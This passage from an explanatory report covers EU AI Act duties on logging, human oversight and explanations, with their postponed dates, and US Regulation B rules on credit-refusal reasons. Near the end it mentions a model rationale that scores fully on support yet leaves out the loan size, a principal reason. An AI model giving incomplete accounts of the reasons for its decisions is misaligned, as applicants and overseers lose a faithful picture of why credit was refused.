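Lawmakers have postponed several of these duties. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and 2 December 2027 as the date for the rules on Annex III systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of 8 July 2026, set the later date.

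Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically so that people can trace how the systems operated. Companies must generally keep these logs for at least six months. Data Governance Signal's *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty* reports that both duties now start in December 2027 and that what they require has not changed.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, which includes interpreting its output and overriding it. It also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, as something overseers must stay aware of. The participants who accepted more wrong answers after reading a model's explanation are an example of this bias. The oversight duty has the same new date, and Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duty itself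 is also unchanged.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to a clear explanation when a company bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right covers most kinds of Annex III system. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the company that used the system has to provide the explanation, not the one that built it, and the right applies even if a human made the final decision.

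The starting date of this right is less clear. *Article 113*, which sets the Act's dates, postpones the first three sections of Chapter III for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the general date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that define them. A lender should take legal advice before assuming it has until December 2027.

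### US rules on refusing credit

US lenders already have to explain refusals under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or did not reach a required score is not enough.

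The official commentary on the regulation adds a requirement of decision faithfulness. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to credit.

| Duty | What support checks can contribute | What the company still needs |
|---|---|---|
| EU logging | Verdicts on each claim, linked to the records | A log of the system's other events, including failures |
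| EU human oversight | Flags that direct people to doubtful claims | Evidence that reviewers catch faults and can override the system |
| EU right to an explanation | Evidence that the stated facts match the file | Evidence of the part the system played in the decision |
| US reasons for refusing credit | Detection of reasons based on facts that are not in the file | Evidence that the stated reasons were the principal ones |

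A refusal notice can therefore have a support score of 1.00 and still break the rule, for instance by leaving out the size of the loan, as the rationale in Pratama and Tseng's example did. An intervention test can detect such an omission.
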